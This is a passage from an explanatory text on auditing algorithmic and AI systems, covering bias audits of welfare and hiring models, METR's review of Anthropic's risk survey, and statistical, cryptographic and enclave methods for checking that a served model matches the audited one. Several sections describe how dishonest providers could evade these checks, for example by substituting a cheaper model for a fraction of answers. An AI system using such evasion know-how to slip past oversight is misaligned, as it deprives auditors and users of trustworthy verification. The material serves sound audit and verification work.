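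Chance could explain some of the bias in the pilot. Suppose there were 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 15 per cent of the men. If the rate for women were 22 per cent higher, it would be 18.3 per cent. The gap would be 3.3 points, with a margin of error of about 3.6. If the rate for men were 30 per cent, the gap would be 6.6 points and the margin about 4.6, so chance would be a less likely explanation. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted another 12 months of testing, but accepted that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. The responsible city official ended the pilot in November 2023.

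The city had also tested its caseworkers and found that they, too, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. When it dropped the model, it went back to relying on those caseworkers. An audit of the model alone would have found the model's bias in the pilot but not the caseworkers' bias.

### An audit by invitation

Pymetrics, which used games to screen job applicants, invited researchers from Northeastern University to audit its system. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues describe the audit in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021). Pymetrics checked each model against the four-fifths rule before any employer used the model. Under this US guideline, each group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's. The rule permits fairly large gaps. A lender that approves 62 per cent of one group and 54 per cent of another would pass, with a ratio of 0.87.

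The company and the researchers agreed in advance on the questions, which included whether the code applied the rule correctly, whether the models used race or sex directly, and whether an employee could bypass the check by accident or on purpose. The researchers examined code and data and concluded that the system did what pymetrics claimed. Testing one finished model could have shown that it met the four-fifths rule, but not that the company's process checked every model.

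Critics pointed out that pymetrics had paid for the audit. Company employees also co-wrote the paper. The paper discloses both facts. Agreeing on the questions beforehand makes it harder for a company to narrow an audit once the results look bad, but the company can also use that negotiation to keep a question out. The audit did not examine whether the games identify people who will do the job well, which a rejected applicant might most want to know.

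### A survey of 16 employees

Documents can matter even more for the most capable AI models, because developers sometimes rely on staff opinion when their tests become too easy. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic claimed that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The model had reached the top of most of the company's tests of independent work, so Anthropic based the claim mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

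METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined this part of the report with access to the survey questions and other unpublished material. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) describes several problems that no test of the model could have revealed.

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1 per cent would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 45 per cent. The survey's introduction said that Anthropic would use the answers to help rule a higher risk level in or out. The table containing the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months, which METR thought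 might encourage lower estimates.

Five of the 16 employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the correct result was 15 negative answers and one missing answer. METR (2026) classed this as a significant issue in the original version of its review, but dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

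METR also objected to the argument itself. Even if people still chose the direction of research, a model that did all the engineering and ran all the experiments could greatly speed up AI progress, with some of the same dangers. A low estimate on the question about replacing a researcher would not rule out such a speed-up.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk is very low, but it relied on other evidence. Its own evaluations suggested that the model was not capable enough, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. Its agreement therefore gives little support to the survey as a method.

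### Checking whether the files are complete

METR saw only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with the five employees. It had no reason to think the company had pressed them to change their answers, but it could not check. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review's publication, although it did not remove anything.

In Amsterdam, privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists designed tests and the city ran them. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that the city could have returned wrong or invented figures. It saw no sign of this, and the results largely matched unpublished internal reports. However, the city could not recreate its original split of the data into training and test sets. Some of its new figures also differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding error.

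Public documents can also be out of date. The Algorithm Register's entry for Smart Check, *Researchworthiness*, was last changed in September 2025. It still lists as advantages that the model treats groups more equally than staff do and is better at choosing cases to investigate. Two years earlier, the pilot had cast serious doubt on the claim about equal treatment and contradicted the one about choosing cases. The entry also describes three stages of human review and training to stop staff from trusting the model too much. To check whether these safeguards worked, an auditor would need records of how often staff rejected the model's advice.

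If the lender hands over its training data and code, the auditor can check them by retraining the model and seeing whether it behaves like the original. A large difference could mean that some records are missing, although small ones may come from randomness in training. Retraining would not have been possible in Rotterdam, because the city withheld the labels. It also can't reveal a failed fairness test that the lender never mentioned, since running a test doesn't change the model's weights. To find one, the auditor would have to search the lender's computer logs directly or hear about it from someone who was there.

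## How can an auditor tell that the tested model is the one in use?

The refused applicant can learn something about her own case from test results only if the auditor tested the model that scored her. The tested model and the one in use can differ even if the lender is honest. Its engineers may retrain the model after the audit, change the approval threshold, or connect the auditor to a server that still runs last month's version.

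A company that serves a language model can store each weight with fewer digits, a change called quantization, which makes the model cheaper to run and slightly alters its answers. It can also rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user's message) or the filters that screen the model's answers. It can also send some requests to a cheaper model while charging for the one it advertised.

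Sometimes the company itself doesn't notice a change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites server bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse. At their peak, the bugs affected 16 per cent of requests to one model, but they went undetected for weeks. In the same year, the Grok chatbot on X ran with an altered system prompt three times.

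In the best-known case of deliberate deception, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen in September 2015 of installing software in about 482,000 diesel cars that turned on the full pollution controls only when it detected an official emissions test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. An auditor can likewise compare a learned model's behaviour in the test with its behaviour in use.

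### Comparing two samples of outputs

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so one unexpected answer doesn't show that the model has changed. The auditor has to compare many answers from the live service with many from a reference copy, such as a model with public weights running on the auditor's own computer. An auditor who has no copy can use answers recorded during the audit instead.

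Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure the distance between the two samples by counting how often a pair of answers has the same word (or fragment of a word) in the same position:

distance = average matches within the reference sample + average matches within the live sample − 2 × average matches between the samples

Suppose the auditor asks the reference copy and the live service to finish the same sentence twice. The reference copy writes "the bank refused" and "the bank declined", and the live service writes "a lender refused" and "a lender declined". The two answers from each source have two matching words. If each answer from the reference copy is paired with each answer from the live service, two of the four pairs have one matching word and two have none, an average of 0.5. The distance is the sum of the two same-source figures minus twice the cross-source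 average, or 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3.

To find out whether chance could explain this, the auditor pools the four answers and calculates the distance for each of the three ways to divide them into two pairs. The distances are 3, 0 and −3. (The estimate can be negative in small samples.) The real division has the largest distance, but a random division would match it one time in three, so four answers are far too few to rule out chance. With hundreds of answers, the auditor tries perhaps 1,000 random divisions and concludes that the models differ if fewer than 5 per cent of them produce a distance at least as large as the real one.

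In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test detected quantization and watermarking (hidden patterns that identify text as machine-written) with a median success rate of 77.4 per cent. It nearly always detected a switch to an unrelated model, but only about three-quarters of switches between certain models in Meta's Llama family.

The researchers then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, spending less than a dollar on each audit. They counted a service as different only if its answers differed from those of Meta's published weights at both of two commonly accepted levels of precision. Eleven services differed, including every one from Perplexity. One Perplexity service's answers differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did.

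A service's answers can be distributed differently without being worse. On a set of programming tasks, the distance between two services' distributions was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, had co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed the audit. The paper discloses this and states that the team did not share the results with any provider before publication.

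### What these tests miss

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) applied the same test to a service that tried to avoid detection by answering only some requests with a quantized model. When the quantized model supplied 20 per cent of the answers, the test raised an alarm about 5 per cent of the time, no more often than it would for an honest provider. For smaller models, the test usually missed the substitution even when every answer came from the quantized version.

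Other simple checks did no better. A program trained to recognise each model's writing style was right about half the time when distinguishing an original from its quantized version, the same as guessing. Standard exams also helped little, since Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 per cent on a general knowledge test and its quantized version scored 77.8. Models could usually name their own family, but their answers about their size or quantization were reliable less than 5 per cent of the time.

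Honest providers can also change a model's answers, for example by adjusting the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, or by discouraging the model from repeating itself. An auditor who compares such a service with a single reference configuration may wrongly accuse the provider of using a different model. In *API-TAIL* (2026), researchers at the company TokenRhythm Technologies set the alarm threshold high enough to tolerate these choices. With 200 requests, their adapted version of Gao, Liang and Guestrin's test then never detected a provider that substituted 10 per cent of the answers.

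TokenRhythm's own method looks for individual answers that the claimed model would be very unlikely to write. The surprisal of a word is −log p, where p is the probability that the claimed model gives it. For each answer, the auditor calculates

z = (actual total surprisal − expected total surprisal) / standard deviation

A reply with an expected surprisal of 40, a standard deviation of 5 and an actual surprisal of 58 has a z-score of (58 − 40)/5 = 3.6. The auditor first finds the temperature at which the batch's z-scores average about zero, which removes most of the effect of honest settings. They then count the replies with a z-score above 3 and raise an alarm if there are more than honest configurations would normally produce.

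The researchers tried this on 26 services that they had classified as honest, and the false alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent for each. They also simulated dishonest services by mixing in real answers from other models. With 10 per cent substitution and 200 requests, the method detected at least 69 per cent of cases in 13 of 16 settings. Under ordinary user settings, however, it never detected 10 per cent substitution by the previous release of the same model when the developer's own platform served that release, even with 400 requests. When another provider served it, the method detected 69 per cent of cases with 200 requests. An auditor therefore can't treat a pass as proof that a service is honest, because the result depends on both which model is substituted and how it is configured.

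Both methods are easiest to use on models with public weights. For a closed model, an outside auditor can usually compare a reseller only with the developer's official service. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, made this comparison for "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. They found 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 papers. They tested 24 endpoints (model connections) at three of the services, and 11 failed a check of whether their answers matched those characteristic of the claimed model. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8 per cent through Google's official service and about 37 per cent through the resellers.

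Zhang and colleagues caution that a difference in accuracy doesn't reveal its cause. Answers that closely match those of another specific model are evidence of substitution, but they don't prove it or show what the operator intended. A pass applies only to the period of the test, because the reseller can switch models afterward.

### Recomputing logged answers

An auditor who has the reference weights and the owner's logs can check individual decisions instead of comparing samples. For the lender's scoring model, the auditor only has to run the refused applicant's logged details through the reference weights and check that the score is 0.57.

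Comparing a language model's outputs exactly usually fails even if the owner is honest, because computers round numbers and the result can depend on the order in which they add them. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8, which it rounds to 101. Servers process many users' requests together, and the order of the additions can vary with how busy the servers are. When two possible next words have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ.

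Cai and colleagues sent 100 queries to several commercial services with random sampling turned off. The outputs never exactly matched those from their own copies of the models. In an experiment cited in *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a large model given the same input 1,000 times, also without random sampling, produced 80 different outputs.

Karvonen and colleagues' method tolerates these small differences. The auditor gives the reference model the logged answer, rather than having it write a new one, and checks for each token (a word or fragment of a word) which token the model would have chosen after the same preceding text. This keeps an early difference from affecting the rest of the comparison.

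The auditor also needs the random seed, a number that determines all the "random" choices the service made. A common way to choose a token is to calculate

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

for every possible token i and pick the one with the highest total. Here ℓᵢ is the token's logit, T is the temperature, and gᵢ is a random number generated from the seed. Suppose T is 1 and the auditor's copy gives "refused" a total of 5.10 + 0.30 = 5.40 and "declined" a total of 4.60 + 0.79 = 5.39. If the log contains "declined", the gap is only 0.01, which rounding could explain. If it contains "approved", with a total of 2.40, the gap is 3.00. The auditor averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the average with the averages from honest runs on different hardware.

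The table gives AUROC scores for how well the method separated honest runs from three kinds of altered run on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model the researchers found most difficult.

| Tokens checked | Weights stored in 4 bits | Working memory stored in 8 bits | Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

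An auditor needs more tokens to keep false accusations rare. When the researchers allowed the method to flag at most 1 per cent of honest batches, its score for 4-bit weights was 0.79 with 100 tokens and 1.00 with 1,000. Under the same limit, the method could not detect the change in temperature even with 10,000 tokens, although a simpler measure based on the probability of each token could.

If random sampling is off, the auditor doesn't need the seed. Karvonen and colleagues used this setting to check five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025. The results for two of them were consistent with the precision they advertised. The other three differed more from the reference, but two of these used an older conversation format, which probably explains much of their difference. The check covers only requests made with random sampling off, and a provider could treat other requests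 differently.

Recomputation shows that the logged answers fit the reference model, but not that the log is complete or that users received those answers. Better statistics can't solve this, so the auditor needs records from outside the company to check both.

### Misleading answers and explanations

Researchers use the term "fairwashing" for making an unfair model appear fair through false answers to auditors or misleading explanations. Goyal and colleagues' experiment with substituted answers showed that an auditor who has only a list of decisions is in a weak position.

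One defence is to make audit queries hard to recognise. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) notes that a company can manipulate an audit more easily if it receives all the queries at once and knows they come from an auditor. Auditors can instead send queries through ordinary customer accounts, spread them over several weeks and write new ones for each audit. This is practical for a chatbot but harder for a lender, because an invented applicant would need a credit history and a false application might break the law.

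An auditor can also compare the lender's answers with records from real applicants, such as the decision letters they received. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) shows that a second source can be useful even if it contains errors. Suppose 2 per cent of the applicants' records are wrong. If the auditor compares 500 of them with an honest lender's answers, about 10 should disagree. Sixteen or more would disagree only about 5 per cent of the time, so the auditor could use 16 as the alarm threshold.

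If the lender had reversed 5 per cent of its answers, the expected number of disagreements would be

500 × (0.05 × 0.98 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 34

and the auditor would almost certainly notice. If it had reversed only 1 per cent, the expected number would be about 15, and the auditor would miss the manipulation more often than not. More accurate records would make smaller manipulations detectable. The records must also come from a fair sample of applicants, since people who volunteer their letters may be mostly those who feel wronged.

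Prior knowledge is a third defence. *Robust ML Auditing* defines an auditor's "prior" as the set of models the auditor could reasonably expect to see, given what they know about the task. If the lender's answers show no gap between groups, but the lender approves people with several missed payments and refuses similar people with none, the answers probably didn't come from a normal lending model. This is a reason to investigate but not proof of dishonesty, because an honest lender may use an unusual model. Prior knowledge alone also can't expose a dishonest lender whose answers look like those of a plausible model.

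Explanations are even harder to check one at a time. If the lender tells an applicant that it refused her because she earns less than 40,000, some possible rule will always fit that explanation. An auditor who collects many explanations can look for contradictions, such as an approved applicant who earns 35,000 but is otherwise the same. A contradiction shows that the stated reason is false or incomplete. If there are none, the auditor knows only that the explanations are consistent with each other, and the lender could still have based its decision on postcode. To rule that out, the auditor would need to test the model itself and then confirm that it is the one in use.

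### Monitoring after release

Repeating a full audit every day would cost too much, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to detect when a model has changed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a service the letter "x" and ask for one token and the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between requests, so they average them over several requests and compare the averages with earlier ones.

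In their experiments, this was enough to detect a single step of further training. They estimate that hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with $146 for Gao, Liang and Guestrin's test. They monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found likely changes at a rate of 2.2 per endpoint per year at the provider Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes, another provider.

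However, only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, returned log probabilities. The 2026 paper by Chauvin and colleagues describes a method for the rest. The auditor looks for inputs where two tokens are almost tied for first place, by sending random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that get more than one answer. If two logits are equal, each token appears half the time. If a small change to the model then raises one of them by 0.01, the probability of that token at temperature T becomes

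p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.01/T))

At a temperature of 1, p is 0.502, and the auditor would need a huge number of requests to notice the change. At a temperature of 0.001, p is 0.99995, so the other token almost never appears. The researchers tried the method on 131 endpoints and found suitable inputs for most of them.

Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. An auditor who tests every hour makes 8,760 comparisons a year, and at the usual 5 per cent significance level, about 438 of them would indicate a change even if the model had stayed the same. Lowering the threshold to 1 in 100,000 would reduce this to about one false alarm in 11 years, but the auditor would then need stronger evidence to detect a small change.

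Even a real alarm may not justify a new audit, because these methods react to new hardware and software as well as to new weights, and they don't show whether the change affects anyone. A sensible next step is to repeat a small part of the original audit. If the lender's approval gap was 4 points and the limit is 5, even a minor change could push the gap over, so the auditor should measure it again. If the gap was 1 point, a quick check may be enough.

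Some changes are important enough to require a new test even if monitoring has raised no alarm. For the lender, these include new weights, thresholds or data sources. For a language model, they include a new system prompt, different filters, or access to tools that let it act on its own. The auditor can require the owner to report such changes, and can check for unreported ones through monitoring. An urgent fix, such as one for a newly discovered safety flaw, may have to go live before the auditor can test it.

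The results of an audit can also become outdated when the model stays the same but the applicants change, which statisticians call drift. Lenders often measure this with the population stability index. They divide scores into bands and compare each band's share of applicants at the time of the audit (e) with its share now (a):

PSI = sum over all bands of (a − e) × ln(a / e)

Suppose 30 per cent of applicants had low scores at the time of the audit, 40 per cent had medium scores and 30 per cent had high scores. If the shares are now 45, 35 and 20 per cent, the population stability index is 0.061 + 0.007 + 0.041, or about 0.11. By a common rule of thumb, a value above 0.1 warrants a closer look and one above 0.25 indicates a major shift. The index can miss changes that matter for fairness, because one group's scores may fall while another's rise, leaving the overall shares the same. An auditor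 concerned about the approval gap should therefore calculate the index separately for each group.

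## Can a decision be proved without revealing the model?

A lender can use cryptographic methods to prove which model refused a particular applicant without showing anyone the model's weights. Statistical tests can suggest that a model has changed, but they can't prove which model made a given decision. Kroll and colleagues set out the basic cryptographic approach almost a decade ago. The decision-maker commits to its rule in advance and later proves that it applied that rule to each case.

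### Committing to the rule in advance

A commitment binds the lender to one set of weights without revealing them. The usual tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one weight in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. If the lender publishes the hash of its weights on 1 March, it can't later pass off other weights as the ones it had on that date.

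Before hashing the file, the lender adds a long random number, called the opening key. Without it, outsiders could guess the contents of a small file. An applicant's form might have a few million plausible combinations of answers, and a computer could quickly hash them all and look for a match.

For the refused applicant, the procedure has four steps:

1. Before using the model, the lender publishes a commitment to its weights and its threshold of 0.60. Kroll and colleagues suggest publishing it somewhere that fixes the date, such as a newspaper.
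2. When she applies, the lender commits to her details and gives her the opening key, so she can check that the commitment contains what she wrote.
3. The lender commits to the outcome, a score of 0.57 and a refusal.
4. The lender proves that the committed model, given the committed details, produces the committed outcome.

After the first three steps, a court could order the lender to open the commitments and recompute the score. But if the lender had committed to a meaningless file or lost the key, the court would know that something was wrong but not what the lender had done. The fourth step avoids this problem, because a lender that committed to a meaningless file could not produce the proof.

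The date matters because a dishonest lender could otherwise choose whom to refuse and then train a model to refuse them. The applicant should also check that her proof refers to the same commitment as everyone else's, or the lender could use a harsher model for some people.

An auditor can print the commitment in the audit report, which lets anyone check whether later decisions came from the audited model. Kroll and colleagues describe how, in elections, the software in use can differ from the approved version. In many places, officials must use certified voting software, but they have often used newer, uncertified versions to get new features or bug fixes.

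Decisions that involve chance need an extra safeguard. Kroll and colleagues' main example is the lottery by which the United States grants 50,000 visas a year. An official who can secretly rerun the draw can repeat it until a favoured applicant wins. To prevent this, Kroll and colleagues propose computing all the random choices from a single seed, made by combining a value the government committed to beforehand with one from a public draw. The same safeguard would suit a language model whose output involves chance.

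### Writing the model as equations

To produce the proof in step 4, the lender first has to write its model as a list of equations in whole numbers. The two-unit network from the earlier verification example is small enough to show this. It refused an applicant with an income of 30,000 and debts of 20,000, so x = (3, 2):

v₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ = 4

v₂ = x₁ − 2 = 1

h₁ = ReLU(v₁) = 4

h₂ = ReLU(v₂) = 1

z = h₁ − h₂ − 4 = −1

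Proof systems can handle addition and multiplication directly, but not ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The lender can replace each ReLU with three conditions:

h × (h − v) = 0, h ≥ 0, h − v ≥ 0

The first condition means that h is either 0 or v, and the other two mean that it is whichever is larger. Suppose the lender falsely claimed that h₁ was 0, to push the score down. The first condition would still hold, since 0 × (0 − 4) = 0, but the third would fail, because h − v would be −4.

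For more complicated functions, the lender can use a precomputed table of inputs and outputs and prove that each pair of values it used appears in the table. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the usual solution for the non-linear parts of a neural network.

Proof systems keep only the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime, so a dishonest lender could "prove" that a large sum was small. If the prime is 101, for example, 60 + 50 gives 9. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system for language models, uses a prime of about 2.1 billion. One step in such a model can add 32,768 products and reach about 537 million, so the system also has to prove that no intermediate value is large enough to wrap round in this way.

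### Checking the equations without seeing the weights

The lender, called the prover, runs the model and records every intermediate value. It encodes this record as polynomials and commits to them. The verifier, who could be the applicant, an auditor or a court, then asks for the polynomials' values at a few random points and checks that the equations hold there.

Checking a few points is enough because two different polynomials can agree in only a few places. For example, x² and x + 6 are equal only when x is 3 or −2. If the lender changes even one value in its record, its polynomial will differ from the correct one almost everywhere, so a random check will almost certainly expose the change. Solberg calculates that a false proof would pass his system's checks about once in 10³¹ attempts.

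A proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing about the secret values except that the statement is true. The prover mixes random numbers into the polynomials so that the few values the verifier sees reveal nothing about the weights. The prover can also derive the verifier's "random" points by hashing its own commitments, since it can't predict the hash before making them. The proof is then a single file that anyone can check later.

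The same method can prove some properties of a model. Kroll and colleagues give the example of proving that an applicant's credit score would be the same if her sex were different. The lender puts the model into the equations twice, once with each sex, and proves that the two scores are equal. This doesn't rule out discrimination through other details that stand in for sex.

### Early proofs of training and audits

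In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) extended these proofs from single decisions to training and whole audits. In their system, ZKAudit, the model's owner commits to its training data and weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor then sends a function to compute, such as a comparison of approval rates, and the owner returns the answer with a proof that it was computed from the committed data and weights.

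The researchers tested this on small image classifiers and a film recommender. Proving one training step on one image took 47.5 to 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision, but checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. Using whole-number arithmetic lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points.

The cost of an audit depended heavily on the question. An audit of whether the recommender was suppressing a particular film cost $0.42 with 600 samples and $10.59 with 14,979, or about 0.07 cents per sample. Checking a set of flower photographs for copyrighted images cost $108. An audit of how the recommender would have behaved under different conditions cost $8,456, because the owner had to prove two complete training runs.

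The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that proofs of training are still much harder to produce than proofs of single decisions. It also describes Confidential-PROFITT, a system that proves the owner trained a decision tree under fairness constraints while keeping both the tree and the data secret. This system could suit a lender that uses a single tree.

For language models, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for models with 0.125 to 13 billion weights. Committing to the weights took roughly two more minutes per billion weights. However, each proof covered a test of only 512 tokens, while developers train large models on billions or trillions of tokens.

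### What proofs of single answers cost now

Proofs for language models have become much cheaper. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* called them computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of weights. By November, Solberg had proved a 4,096-token run of a 32-billion-weight model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor (GPU), for about 6.4 cents.

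The table compares four measurements. The first comes from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026). The second comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which timed an older system called zkLLM. The last two come from Solberg, who reports on his own system and on Anthropic's FlashProve.

| Model | Weights | Text covered | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.8 billion | 16 tokens | 526 seconds, on 32 processor threads |
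| Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | One run of the model | 388 seconds |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds, on one GPU |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 401 billion, of which each token uses about 16 billion | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds on average, in batches of 24 on one GPU |

The systems used different hardware and proved different things, so the table can't show how proving time grows with model size. Within one system, larger models take longer. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, the time rose from 104 seconds for the small version of GPT-2 to 222 for the medium one and 526 for the large one. But the proof method can matter more than size. According to Solberg, the system that Qu, Sun and colleagues describe in *zkGPT* takes about 22 seconds to produce a proof for GPT-2 on an ordinary processor.

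Proving a whole model in one piece can also exhaust memory. An older tool that worked this way produced proofs of more than 14 megabytes and ran out of memory on larger models. *NanoZK* (2026) splits a model into parts and proves each one separately, with proofs of under 4 kilobytes per part.

Even the new systems are slow compared with running the model. A proof in Solberg's system takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same text. The proofs also aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, so he recommends the system only for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve does hide the weights, but by default each proof covers only a single token, the one the model ranks as most likely to come next. It doesn't check whether the provider made the random choices honestly when generating text.

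Both systems prove the output of a whole-number version of the model, which doesn't always give the same answers as the original. Solberg's version chose the same next token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions in a test text. On a general knowledge exam, the whole-number versions of two newer models scored within 1.6 points of the originals. The loss of quality is small, but the proof covers only the whole-number version, so the provider has to serve that version to its customers and the auditor has to test it.

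*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid this problem by proving the original calculation within a margin for rounding errors. To reduce computation, the system checks only a random sample of the calculation. If half of the work is wrong, the probability that 105 random checks all miss it is 0.5¹⁰⁵. The probability has to be this small because a dishonest provider could keep redoing the proof until the sample missed the errors.

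With Song's default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the work, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass every time. He argues that the common ways to save money, such as sending a whole request to a cheaper model, would affect more than half. Lowering this limit from half to 10 per cent would make a proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. The system is at an early stage, since a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds.

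*Towards Verifiable AI* describes a protocol that needs less computation and also checks only part of the calculation. The provider commits to all the intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals the ones along certain paths through the network. Each proof must include the weights on those paths, so it exposes a small part of the model.

Cost is less of a concern for a lender, because its model is tiny by comparison. ZKAudit's price of 0.07 cents per sample suggests that proofs for small models were already affordable in 2024. Scaramuzza and colleagues consider full proofs best suited to on-demand audits, where a regulator might ask for proofs of a few hundred disputed refusals. For a constant stream of decisions, they describe a cheaper system in which the model's owner commits to every answer but proves only a random sample.

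### Running the audit inside a sealed chip

Secure hardware is a faster way to link a result to a model. Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a protected area with encrypted memory that the computer's owner can't read or alter. The chip computes a hash of the program it loaded and signs the hash with a secret key built in by the manufacturer. Anyone can check this signed statement, called an attestation, with the manufacturer's public key.

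Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves to audit language models when the developer and the auditor don't trust each other:

1. The enclave starts up, creates an encryption key and attests to both the key and its own software.
2. The developer checks the attestation and sends in the encrypted weights. The auditor does the same with the test questions and the code that marks the answers.
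3. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, the code and the questions to the result. It publishes this statement in a public log.
4. When the model goes into use, a second enclave checks that its weights have the same hash. It then signs each answer, together with the user's request and the audit result.

The developer never sees the questions, so it can't train the model to pass, and the auditor never sees the weights. The refused applicant would get a signed record that the audited model had produced her score from her details.

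The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's cloud service with Llama-3.1-8B. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a GPU without an enclave, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. Most of the difference came from using an ordinary processor, since the same processor cores cost $2.61 even without the enclave. The researchers expect a version on GPUs with built-in enclaves to cost perhaps five times as much as normal use.

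The prototype also had too little memory for the full model, so it ran a compressed version, which scored 51.4 per cent on a knowledge test. The full model scored 58.9 per cent on a GPU, although it could also handle longer inputs. The system can attest that the compressed model was made from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. If the developer deploys the full model, an audit of the compressed version provides only indirect evidence about the deployed model.

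An attestation is only as trustworthy as the company that made the chip. Someone who stole the signing key or broke into the enclave could also sign false results. Schnabl and colleagues cite several types of attack that have succeeded, including inferring secrets from a chip's behaviour and tampering with its memory. An attestation identifies the version of the enclave's software, so users can reject versions with known flaws, but this doesn't protect them from flaws that nobody has reported.

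An auditor could run the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers, and each user could rely on whichever they trusted. But the weights and the questions would then be in several places, and a single broken enclave could leak them. Song adds that enclaves tie the audit to particular chips, so a provider that runs on Google's or Amazon's own AI chips might not be able to use enclaves.

Mathematical proofs don't require this trust in the manufacturer, but they still depend on correct software. According to Solberg, Anthropic verified FlashProve's protocol using a program that checks mathematical arguments, but only tested the code that implements the protocol.

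### Letting the owner do most of the testing

An auditor often wants to know a rate, such as the share of applicants that a model wrongly refuses. Measuring it can take a lot of work if someone has to judge each case, as Amsterdam's investigators did. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how the model's owner can do most of this work without the auditor having to trust the results.

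Suppose the lender claims that it wrongly refuses 8 per cent of applicants, and the auditor will tolerate an error of g. In the simplest version of the method:

1. The auditor draws about 1/g² applications at random and sends them to the lender.
2. The lender evaluates all of them and returns a result for each.
3. The auditor checks that the results average 8 per cent, then independently evaluates about 1/g of the cases, chosen at random.

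To make a rate in this sample look 1 percentage point lower than it is, the lender has to falsify at least 1 per cent of the results. If the auditor rechecks 100 cases, the chance of finding at least one false result is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. With 300 cases, it is 95 per cent.

For a tolerance of 1 percentage point, g is 0.01, which gives these rough numbers of evaluations:

| | Auditor | Owner |
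|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 10,000 | None |
| Interactive proof | 100 | 10,000 |

The numbers depend on how confident the auditor wants to be. With plain sampling, the auditor needs up to about 9,600 cases for a margin of error of 1 percentage point at 95 per cent confidence. With the owner's help, the auditor could recheck only 300 of them, but any undetected false results would add to the sample's 1-point margin. To keep the total error to 1 point, the auditor would have to enlarge the sample and recheck more cases.

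Couteau and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can do much better. They also describe a more complicated version that needs about the same number of evaluations but requires the owner to send less data.

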